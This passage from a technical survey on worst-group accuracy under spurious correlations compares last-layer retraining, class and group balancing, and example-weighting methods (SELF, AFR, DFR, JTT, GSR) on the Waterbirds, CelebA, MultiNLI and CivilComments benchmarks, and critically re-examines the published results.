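The claim that SELF needs less than 3% of the held-out class labels also needs qualification. A set of 500 examples is 1.2% of the MultiNLI pool of 41,231 and 2.2% of the CivilComments pool of 22,590, but 5% of the CelebA pool of 9,934. The Waterbirds pool has only 600 examples, so even 20 are 3.3%. Tuning $n$ also requires labeling enough examples to try the largest value, and the other half of the validation set needs both class and group labels for tuning.

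### Wrong labels and uncertainty

Wrong labels can make up much of JTT's error set, and they are a bigger risk for SELF's misclassification rule. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out that the rule keeps only the errors with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. In the CelebA pool, a 10% noise rate would produce about 990 wrong labels, compared with 91 blond men, so all 500 examples the rule selects could be mislabelled.

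Stromberg and colleagues, who introduced KNN-RAD, also use its neighbour vote to correct class labels before SELF selects examples. They warn against using neighbours to spread group labels, because a trained network's features cluster much more tightly by class than by group. Disagreement SELF should be less affected by wrong labels because it doesn't use labels to select examples, but they tested only the misclassification version.

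Uncertainty is a more recent signal. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train the last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of $K$ classes. The uncertainty of a prediction is

$$u=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e_k}$$

With two classes, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when there are eight units of it. In the second stage, a correctly classified example gets a weight of 1 and a misclassified one gets $u$. Because $u$ is never greater than 1, an error never counts for more than a correct prediction under this formula, although Ye and colleagues describe it as upweighting the errors. The rule only reduces the weight of confident errors, which are the ones AFR emphasizes most. That could protect against wrong labels, but their class-balanced sampling is a more likely source of the gain in WGA than this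 weighting.

Their one controlled comparison uses chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with groups defined by diagnosis, race and gender. Every method in it that corrects for group differences uses the same half of the validation set. WGA was 73.6% for their method, 72.7% for DFR, 72.4% for AFR and 60.4% for JTT. The 1.2-point lead over AFR is smaller than the variation between AFR's runs. By the counts they list, the smaller class has 54 test images spread over six combinations of race and gender, so 1.2 points would be less than one image in any of those groups. On the four standard benchmarks, they copied most of the results for other methods from earlier papers, and for CivilComments they mixed scores from the 16-group and 4-group rules.

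In 2026, Kumar proposed sensitivity to blurring as a signal. It depends on more than the prediction and the class, so the CelebA bound does not apply to it. The blur test flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, yet the majority groups lost only one or two points of accuracy. Kumar infers that missing minority examples is worse than flagging too many majority ones. That may hold on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the extra weight on blond women kept AFR from balancing the groups. Kumar did not test the signal on CelebA or compare it with other methods under matched conditions.

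## Why retraining on held-out data helps: class balance and group balance

AFR and SELF favour particular held-out examples, but in 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer on held-out data is often enough if the classes are balanced. They called this a "free lunch" because it seemed to raise WGA without extra data or group labels. Hill and colleagues later traced most of the gain to a better mix of groups in the retraining data, or to a weak baseline.

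### Class-balanced last-layer retraining

The method changes the simplified version of DFR so that each minibatch samples classes, rather than groups, equally often. All settings are fixed in advance, so it needs no group labels, even for tuning.

LaBonte and colleagues first refitted the last layer on half of the validation set. On average over the four benchmarks, this gave 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% when they refitted without balancing the classes. The average hides large differences between datasets. The group counts explain most of them, since balancing the classes also changes the share of the smallest group:

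| Validation data | Smallest group's share | Share after class balancing | WGA, no balancing | WGA, balanced classes | WGA, simplified DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 4.7% | 18.6% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On CivilComments, balancing the classes happens to give each of the four groups between 19% and 31% of the weight, and WGA comes close to DFR's. On CelebA, blond men still get only 3% of the weight, as with AFR at $\gamma=0$. The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced, so nothing changes.

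In a second experiment, LaBonte and colleagues varied group balance while keeping the classes balanced. They started with a group-balanced retraining set and replaced worst-group examples with others of the same class, so the total stayed constant. On CelebA, WGA was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 of them and 61.1% with only two or three, which is still 17 points above ERM without class balancing. On CivilComments, replacing nearly all of the worst group lowered WGA only from 76.1% to 75.3%. On Waterbirds, it lowered WGA from 90.4% to 53.5%, far below ERM's 72.4%. Refitting the last layer can therefore make a network much worse if the retraining set lacks minority examples.

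### The "free lunch" split

The stronger claim concerns someone who has only a training set. LaBonte and colleagues proposed the following:

1. Split the training set at random, with 95% for the network and 5% for the last layer.
2. Train the whole network on the 95%, sampling the classes equally often.
3. Fit a new last layer on the 5%, again sampling the classes equally often.

They compared this with training on everything, and also with refitting the last layer on the data the network had already seen. These are the worst-group accuracies:

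| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the training data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| The same, with the last layer refitted on the same data | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| ERM on 95%, last layer refitted on the other 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The split raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points on CivilComments and 8 on CelebA, does not change it on Waterbirds, and lowers it by 3 points on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues report a gain of up to 17% and list Waterbirds among the datasets that improve, which does not match these figures. The 17% probably comes from results they give elsewhere, 77.4% for Waterbirds and 77.9% for CivilComments, as the best of four splits.

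The gain on CivilComments seems to come from the held-out data being new to the network, since the 5% has the same skewed groups as the 95% and refitting on seen data does almost nothing. LaBonte and colleagues did not establish why new data helps. They suggested that the split fails on MultiNLI because ERM there still improves with more data, so holding some back hurts performance.

### Neural collapse and maximum margins

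Hill and colleagues began with a two-part hypothesis. The first part concerned neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the feature vectors of a class's training examples converge toward the class mean. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so the waterbird mean would represent a waterbird on water, and a last layer fitted to such means would misclassify new waterbirds on land. Collapse affects only the training data, so a last layer fitted to held-out features would avoid this problem.

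The second part concerned the new layer. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the unregularized logistic loss gradually turns it toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier theory had linked this classifier to good worst-group accuracy.

To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class means:

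$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around their average, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The value approaches zero as the features collapse. Each image had 100,352 features, so storing the two matrices would take 150 GiB. Hill and colleagues avoided storing them by using random vectors $z$ with independent standard normal entries. For any square matrix $M$, the average of $z^\top Mz$ equals the trace of $M$, and calculating the trace this way takes about 2 MiB.

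$\mathcal{NC}_1$ did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. A Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, showed the same result on Waterbirds and CelebA.

A weakness of this measurement is that Hill and colleagues apparently used the features at each of 49 image positions, since 100,352 is 2,048 times 49. ResNet-50's last layer receives only each feature's average over those positions, and the averages could collapse even if the separate values do not.

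An earlier workshop version by Hill and colleagues gives a better reason to reject the hypothesis. With smaller networks, they did find partial collapse on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where $\mathcal{NC}_1$ ended at least ten times higher on held-out data than on training data. But the free-lunch split did not help on those two datasets. It helped on CelebA and CivilComments, where they found no partial collapse.

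The experiments did not support the margin half of the hypothesis either. The refitted layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps, which is consistent with a theoretical convergence rate that can be as slow as $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

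*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, when features have heavy tails, dropping examples until all groups are the same size lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier. A larger group has more extreme examples, which push the boundary toward the smaller group, and equal sizes remove this advantage. Because the improvement depends on balancing the groups, the theory gives little reason to expect one from the free-lunch split, which leaves them skewed.

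### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly. They set the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the retraining set. They kept the classes balanced and the total size of each set constant. Retraining at a ratio of 1 is DFR. For comparison, they trained ERM networks on both sets together, so that both approaches used the same amount of data.

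Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the retraining set had a higher ratio than the training set. It reduced WGA when the ratio was lower and scored about the same as ERM when the ratios were equal. The pattern was the same for the Swin Transformer. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because WGA fell as the retraining set approached group balance.

Hill and colleagues also report that WGA after retraining correlates strongly with the WGA of ERM. The coefficients exceed 0.99 on CivilComments and range from 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds, but from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. The workshop version reported more than 0.99 for CelebA. These coefficients are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratios, because two curves that rise together correlate strongly even if one is far above the other.

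The design also makes the Waterbirds retraining sets very small. A fifth of the training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, so a set with four equal groups can have only about 44 images. The total is held constant, so at a ratio of 0.05 each class has about one minority image. The general pattern is believable, but the exact values on Waterbirds depend on a few images.

### Where the earlier gains came from

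On CelebA and CivilComments, the free-lunch split looked good partly because the baseline was poor. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling while training the whole network. With long training, this method does badly on both datasets, so retraining the last layer had a lot of room to improve on it.

When Hill and colleagues did not balance the classes in either stage, retraining on equally skewed data either lowered WGA or left it within one standard deviation of ERM on each of the four datasets. With the classes balanced, the best ERM network was about as good as the best retrained one. Of the 48 combinations on the three datasets with uneven classes, three beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments. With that many combinations and three runs of each, a few such results could easily be chance.

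The large gain on Waterbirds comes instead from refitting the last layer on the validation set, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Balancing the classes there gives each group a quarter of the weight, which makes the method equivalent to DFR, so the scores of 92.6% and 92.4% measure the same thing. Refitting on these images without any balancing still gives 88.0%. The gain disappears when the retraining data come from the training set.

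The validation images also help a network that simply trains on them. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, adding half of the validation set to the training set raised the worst-group accuracy of class-balanced ERM from 72.6% to 81.9%, because it more than doubled the size of both minority groups. The same addition raised worst-group accuracy by less than two points on the other three datasets. Nearly half of the 20-point gap between ordinary class-balanced ERM and DFR on Waterbirds therefore comes from better data, and the rest from using those data to refit the last layer.

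Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, also attributes the gains from retraining mainly to group balance. Zhang co-authored the paper by Hill and colleagues, though, so this is not independent confirmation.

The original claim is partly right, because retraining can bring a badly balanced network up to the WGA of the best class-balanced one. On CelebA, a network trained with reweighted classes had very poor WGA, but a new class-balanced last layer brought it within one standard deviation of the best full network. LaBonte and colleagues had found that networks trained without any class balancing were at most 2.6 points behind networks class-balanced from the start, after class-balanced retraining on validation data. Someone with a trained network can therefore correct its class balance without training the whole network again.

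### Balancing classes while training the whole network

There are three common ways to balance classes:

- Dropping removes examples at random, once before training, until every class is as small as the smallest.
- Resampling keeps all the data but draws the classes equally often.
- Reweighting multiplies the loss on the rarer class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is about 5.7 on CelebA.

Resampling and reweighting give the same loss on average. All three methods can also balance groups if group labels are available.

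Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared dropping and resampling with JTT and group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and the stopping point by WGA on the validation set. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
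|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Classes resampled | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Classes balanced by dropping | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups resampled | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups balanced by dropping | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

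Careful tuning alone raises ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 79.7%, compared with the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues reported. Balancing the classes by resampling does at least as well as ERM on all four datasets, while balancing them by dropping examples does worse on three. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore advise against dropping examples to balance classes.

MultiNLI gives an idea of how noisy these results are. Its three classes differ by fewer than 300 examples, so balancing them by removing examples discards only about 0.15% of the training pairs, which can hardly explain a 2.7-point drop. Differences of this size elsewhere in the table may also be noise.

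LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about dropping and resampling. They trained ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network than ResNet, and BERT, for text, with standard settings and no early stopping, until the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, resampling and reweighting worked at first, but WGA then collapsed as training continued and ended no higher than without class balancing.

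They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group in the rarer class. With resampling, each photo of a blond man appears about 67 times over 20 passes through CelebA, compared with 12 times for each photo of a non-blond person. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Dropping failed on Waterbirds instead. It cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, including a small group needed for training, the landbirds on water, which falls from 184 to about 56. CelebA has no such small group in its larger class, because non-blond people are split almost evenly between women and men. Dropping there removes only non-blond people, so the share of the data made up by the 1,387 blond men triples.

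Early stopping helps reconcile the two sets of results. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to decide when to stop training, so they could pick a network from before the collapse. In their training curves, WGA with resampling peaks early and then declines. When they excluded early stopping and strong regularization, average WGA over the four datasets fell by 6.5 points with resampled classes and by 12 with resampled groups, but by only 1.5 when they balanced the groups by dropping examples.

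Theory for linear models supports this. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues note that, on separable data without regularization, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin classifier whatever positive weights the examples have, although dropping examples can change that classifier. Similarly, a network that fits all its training data has little loss left to reweight. It still makes errors on held-out data, so class weights can affect the new last layer. This may be why class balancing on CivilComments did so little for the full network and so much for the last layer.

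The disagreement about CivilComments is harder to settle. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 51.2% by dropping, the lowest score in their table, whereas LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that a milder form of dropping worked best. They probably also score on different groups. LaBonte and colleagues use four, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues mention the merged attribute only for training group DRO, which suggests that they score on the 16 overlapping groups.

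Balancing groups instead of classes does not always prevent the collapse. Hill and colleagues found that resampling and reweighting groups failed on CelebA and CivilComments over long training, and that reweighting also failed on MultiNLI. Dropping examples to equalize the groups worked on Waterbirds because it keeps every example from the smallest group.

On MultiNLI, no form of balancing comes near group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 78.0%. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation, so a network has to learn much more than the shortcut to classify the rest. Dropping pairs until the groups are the same size would leave about 9,100 of the 206,175. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss of data cancels out the benefit of removing a fairly mild spurious correlation.

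### Mixing dropping and resampling

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues combined dropping and resampling in a method called mixture balancing. It first drops examples from the larger class until that class is, for example, three times the size of the smaller one, then resamples to balance the classes. The network trains on more of the larger class than it would with dropping alone, and repeats examples from the smaller class less often than with resampling alone.

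Mixing did better than dropping, resampling or reweighting on Waterbirds (81.1% with a 2:1 ratio) and CivilComments (77.6% with 3:1), but dropping alone was best on CelebA (74.1%). The CivilComments score is 17 points above the class-balanced ERM baseline in the free-lunch experiment and only three points below the score from the split itself. The two papers used different batch sizes and lengths of training, so the three-point gap may not be due to retraining.

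On all three datasets, selecting the balancing method by the lowest accuracy on any class led to the same choice as selecting by WGA, so the choice did not require group labels. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since every other setting was fixed.

### Comparing methods with a class-balanced baseline

A method that claims to improve WGA without group labels should be compared with a class-balanced network trained on the same data and tuned with the same labels. For example, JTT beat ERM by 34 points on CelebA in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, resampling the classes beat JTT by 7 points on CelebA and came within a point of it on the other datasets. JTT may have been at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had more settings to tune with the same 50 trials. But even JTT's originally published scores are below those of class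 resampling on CelebA and less than two points above them on Waterbirds and CivilComments. They are clearly higher only on MultiNLI, at 72.6% compared with 68.0%.

The baseline should also include more than one way of balancing, because resampling can collapse on CelebA and dropping examples can fail on Waterbirds. If a method fits its last layer on validation images, the baseline needs those images too. For a last-layer method such as AFR, class-balanced retraining on the same held-out examples is a second useful baseline. It takes little extra work because it is nearly the same as AFR with $\gamma=0$.

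## Setting the weights, group shares and regularization of the last layer

Refitting a last layer on held-out data requires choosing how much weight to give each example. DFR discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size, while AFR and class-balanced retraining keep every example and give the rare ones more weight. Which works better depends largely on the ratio $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features entering the last layer and $n$ is the number of retraining examples.

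### Discarding examples or weighting them

When $d/n$ is close to 0, there is plenty of data for estimating the layer, so the choice between upweighting the minority and downsampling the majority hardly matters. For example, giving each minority example four times the weight has the same effect as discarding three quarters of the majority.

When $d/n$ is between 0 and 1, the last layer often cannot fit all its examples, so the weights influence which ones it misclassifies. Discarding examples also works, but it reduces $n$ and so raises $d/n$.

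When $d/n$ is above 1, a linear layer can generally fit every label. Without regularization, training then drives every loss toward zero regardless of the loss weights, so the weights stop mattering. Discarding examples can still change the result, and so can using a loss function that enforces a wider margin for the rare class. In logistic regression, the weights can stop mattering even when $d/n$ is below 1, because well-separated classes can be linearly separable with fewer features than examples.

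Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived a weight for the middle range. In their model, a rare class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data and a common class the remaining $\pi_-$. Each class has Gaussian features with independent noise of variance one, and the two class means lie at a distance $s$ on either side of the origin. The layer minimizes squared error, with weight 1 on common examples and $\rho$ on rare ones. As $d$ and $n$ grow with $\delta=d/n$ fixed, the two classes have equal error when

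$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the class ratio, which is the usual weight. The second is zero at $\delta=0$ and grows with $\delta$. In terms of the class counts $n_+$ and $n_-$, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}$$

With 1,000 examples, of which 200 are rare, and 200 features, the weight is $(800-100)/(200-100)=7$, although the class ratio is 4.

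The class ratio falls short because the layer partly adapts to each example it trains on. In least squares, including an example in the fit removes a fraction of the error that the layer would otherwise make on it, and these fractions add up to $d$ across all examples. At the balancing weight, each class accounts for half of that total. The fit therefore removes half ($100/200$) of the error on each rare example and an eighth ($100/800$) of the error on each common one. An example pulls on the layer in proportion to its weight times its remaining error. A rare example with weight 7 has a pull of $7\times\frac12=3.5$ and a common one has a pull of $\frac78$, a ratio of 4. A nominal weight of 4 would act like a weight of about 2.8.

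A weight can equalize the errors only if there are more than $d/2$ rare examples, that is, $\delta<2\pi_+$, because the fraction removed from a rare example cannot reach 1. Otherwise the rare class has the higher error at every weight.

### How much the larger weight helps

Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. At the balancing weight, both classes have the error

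$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-}$$

For discarding, the formula is the same with $\Delta=\delta/(2\pi_+)$. With $s=2$ and the counts above, $\Delta$ is 0.3125 for weighting and 0.5 for discarding, which gives errors of 5.5% and 9.1%. The other rows of the table come from solving the equations of Stromberg and colleagues at other weights:

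| Treatment of the rare class | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Mean of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Weight 2 | 6.6% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Weight 4 (class ratio) | 5.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Weight 7 (equal errors) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Weight 10 | 5.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Discarding to equal size | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Discarding examples leaves 400 for 200 features and helps the rare class barely more than doing nothing, so weighting is clearly better here. Raising the weight from the class ratio of 4 to the corrected value of 7 matters much less. It lowers the error on the rare class by only about 0.1 points and raises the error on the common class by 1.4, although Stromberg and colleagues write that the corrected weight strongly outperforms the class ratio.

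They also call the balancing weight optimal, because they assume that more weight on a class always lowers that class's error. Their own equations show that this can fail, because a large weight makes the layer depend heavily on a few examples. At $d/n=0.3$ the balancing weight is 13 and both errors are 8.4%. The plain class ratio of 4 is better for both classes, with errors of 7.9% on the rare class and 5.2% on the common one. Discarding gives 17.9%. The formula is therefore more useful as the upper end of a search over weights than as a default.

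Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on recognizing straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the people have it, and on telling planes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with planes cut to 9% of the images. They fine-tuned ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and refitted its last layer with squared error on random samples of held-out images. They repeated the refit ten times for each sample size.

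The smallest samples had 20 images and the layer had at least 128 features, so the formula has no solution for those samples if $d$ is the number of features. Instead, $d$ was set to the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance in the features, which was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. For 20 images, this gives weights of 5.3 for CelebA and 21.5 for CIFAR-10, compared with class ratios of 3.8 and 10.1. The larger weights gave better worst-class accuracy on both tasks. A third task, deer against horses, had nine such directions, so the formula has no solution for 20 images, and no weight up to 60 equalized the errors.

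These results support the idea that smaller samples need larger weights, but a sample of 20 from CIFAR-10 contains only one or two planes, and the 99% cutoff is a rule of thumb. With 1,000 CelebA images, the formula and the class ratio give nearly the same weight, and neither gave the best one.

The theory also concerns classes rather than groups. Balancing the classes in this model mostly moves the decision threshold, which does not correct a layer that relies on the background.

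### Regularization and averaging when features outnumber examples

DFR on image data falls outside the range of the formula. Each balanced subset has fewer examples than features:

| Dataset | Features | Balanced subset | $d/n$ | Whole validation set | $d/n$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 532 | 3.8 | 1,199 | 1.7 |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 728 | 2.8 | 19,867 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 768 | 3,678 | 0.21 | 82,462 | 0.01 |

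Keeping every example would bring the ratio of features to examples well below 1 for CelebA, but not for Waterbirds. Equalizing the errors of the two Waterbirds classes with weights alone would take more than 1,024 waterbird images, and the validation set has 266. Without regularization, the last layer would fit all the validation images whatever their weights.

With a penalty on its parameters, the last layer can no longer bring every loss to zero, so the weights matter again. The penalty also makes the layer less able to fit noise. DFR's $\ell_1$ penalty does this by reducing the number of features the layer uses, which helps explain why DFR did worse on Waterbirds without it.

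In the Gaussian example, regularization matters more than the choice between discarding and weighting. A very strong $\ell_2$ penalty makes the layer assign each point to the class with the nearer mean. With $d/n=0.2$, the worst-class error then falls from 9.1% to 3.0% for discarding, while weighting by the class ratio gives 3.3%. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3%. The example favors the penalty because its noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, but it shows why discarding may hurt DFR less than the unregularized theory predicts.

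Averaging over ten random subsets uses some of the data that a single subset discards. On Waterbirds, one subset contains 28% of the landbirds, and ten together contain about 96%. Averaging therefore reduces the variation due to which landbirds are drawn. It cannot reduce the variation due to the 266 waterbirds, which are the same in every subset, so an unusual or mislabelled waterbird on land affects all ten fits.

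### Whitening the features

An $\ell_2$ penalty has a side effect that depends on the scale of the features. In their 2026 paper on whitening, Holstege and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the directions in which the features vary. If direction $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$ and $v_j$ measures how strongly the classifier's score responds to a change of one standard deviation along it, the penalty is

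$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. Suppose the background direction has 25 times the variance of the bird direction. Making the score respond equally strongly to the bird then costs 25 times as much. Whitening rotates and rescales the features so that every direction has variance one, which removes this advantage. It needs no group labels.

Whitening does not remove the spurious correlation. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in a model with many noise features, the whitened classifier's weights on the core and spurious features approach the least-squares weights. When both features are equally clear and the spurious one matches the label 90% of the time, nearly all the weight goes to the core feature. But in the two-feature example used earlier to explain DFR, the spurious feature predicted the label more reliably in the training data, so the least-squares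 weights strongly favoured it, and equalizing the variances would not correct them.

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on a plain linear classifier, fitted with balanced classes and an $\ell_2$ penalty to the features of a fine-tuned network. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. Standardizing each feature separately, as DFR does, thus lowered this classifier's worst-group accuracy by about ten points. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words may not correspond to a high-variance direction and may be useful for the task.

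Adding whitening to DFR and AFR raised worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds, and the version of the dataset used was unusually hard. Holstege and colleagues split the data at random, which left 13 waterbirds on land in the validation set instead of 133, so each balanced subset had only 52 images. They also used an $\ell_2$ penalty for DFR instead of the original $\ell_1$. The gain may be smaller with the standard split and penalty.

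With few examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and whitening scales them up so much that the classifier can use them to memorize labels. Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this. If each DFR subset is whitened separately, the ten layers must be converted back to the original features before they are averaged.

### Whether the groups should have equal weight

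Equal group weights match a test in which all groups count equally, but they also make the layer depend more on a few minority examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, analyzed this trade-off for linear regression. Two groups share the same slopes but have intercepts $a_0$ and $a_1$. If group 1 makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test data, the share of the weight that minimizes expected test loss is approximately

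$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_1-a_0)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With unlimited data, $\eta$ is zero and the test share is best. With less data, the best share moves back toward the training share.

With a 20% minority again, equal groups at test time, $(d+1)/n=0.2$, and both $\sigma^2$ and the intercept gap equal to 1, we get $\eta=1.25$ and $p^*=1/3$. A minority example should then get 2 times the weight of a majority example, compared with 4 times under the class ratio and 7 times under the formula of Stromberg and colleagues.

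The two papers' conclusions differ mainly because the 2024 formula minimizes average loss, while the other equalizes the errors of two classes. The mean error in the earlier table is also lower at a weight of 2 than at 4 or 7. For worst-group accuracy, the average-loss formula may give the minority too little weight.

Holstege and colleagues also proposed a method for learning the weights from data. It fits the last layer with the current group weights, measures the loss on a separate validation set, adjusts the weights to lower this loss, and refits the layer. They applied it to five methods, including DFR and last-layer versions of JTT and group DRO, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The accuracy measure they optimized improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. Most gains were below one point, and the largest was 5.6.

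Optimizing the weights helped most on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset. On smaller subsets of CelebA, the benefit peaked at about a tenth of the original data and declined below that, probably because the validation set became too small to choose weights reliably. Optimized weights also made accuracy less sensitive to the strength of the $\ell_1$ penalty.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked which mixes of groups work as well as equal shares. In a Gaussian model with one core and one spurious feature, they calculated the average accuracy over four groups for a grid of training mixes. No mix can beat equal shares in this model, since the best classifier for balanced training data is also the best one for a balanced test. Equal shares gave 92.1%, but many unequal mixes came very close, and the best tenth of all mixes reached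 at least 91.8%.

One reason is that a spurious attribute carries no information about the class if it is equally common in every class. If 87% of waterbirds and 87% of landbirds are on water, the background gives no clue to the bird, even though the groups are far from equal in size. One of Pan and colleagues' resampling experiments came close to this. They started with 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images in groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444. Cutting the groups to equal size left 28 images in each, or 112 in all. Their method kept 454 images, in groups of 190, 28, 209 and 27. The classes are almost balanced, and the more common background appears in 87% of one class and 89% of the other.

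Training the whole network on the 454 images gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%. The result listed for the 112 images cannot be right, because the worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the average over groups (77.7%). If those two numbers were swapped, using 454 images instead of 112 raised worst-group accuracy by about seven points.

The same idea would let DFR discard far fewer images on CelebA. A retraining set with 182 men and 2,874 women in each class would have 6,112 images instead of 728, and gender would not predict hair colour. But blond men would make up only 3% of the set, so their accuracy could still suffer.

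Pan and colleagues tested unequal shares in the second stage of DFR, SELF and AFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, keeping the size of the retraining set fixed. They report that worst-group accuracy stayed about the same for DFR and SELF and stayed the same or improved for AFR. Equal shares are therefore a safe default, but they aren't necessary when collecting data. Pan and colleagues also added data step by step from three skewed starting mixes. In all 12 comparisons, following the gradient of predicted accuracy gave higher worst-group accuracy after 15 steps than moving straight toward balance. They chose those starting mixes because the theory predicted a large difference there.

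### Using a small labelled set to weight other examples

Group weights treat all members of a group alike and require the group of every weighted example. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* proposes a method, GSR, that gives each example its own weight and needs group labels only on a separate target set:

1. Split the data without group labels into two parts, and train the network on one of them with ERM.
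2. Fit a new last layer on the other part, using the current example weights and an $\ell_2$ penalty.
3. For each of these examples, estimate how a slightly larger weight would change the loss of every group in the target set.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would lower the loss, with most emphasis on the groups with high error. Then refit the layer and repeat.

Influence functions make step 3 possible without refitting the layer once for every example. At the fitted solution, the gradients of the weighted losses and the penalty cancel. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the weight of example $i$ upsets this balance by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell_i$, and the layer's parameters shift by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ to restore it. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The loss $L_g$ of target group $g$ therefore changes by $\varepsilon$ times

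$$I_{i,g}=-\nabla L_g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

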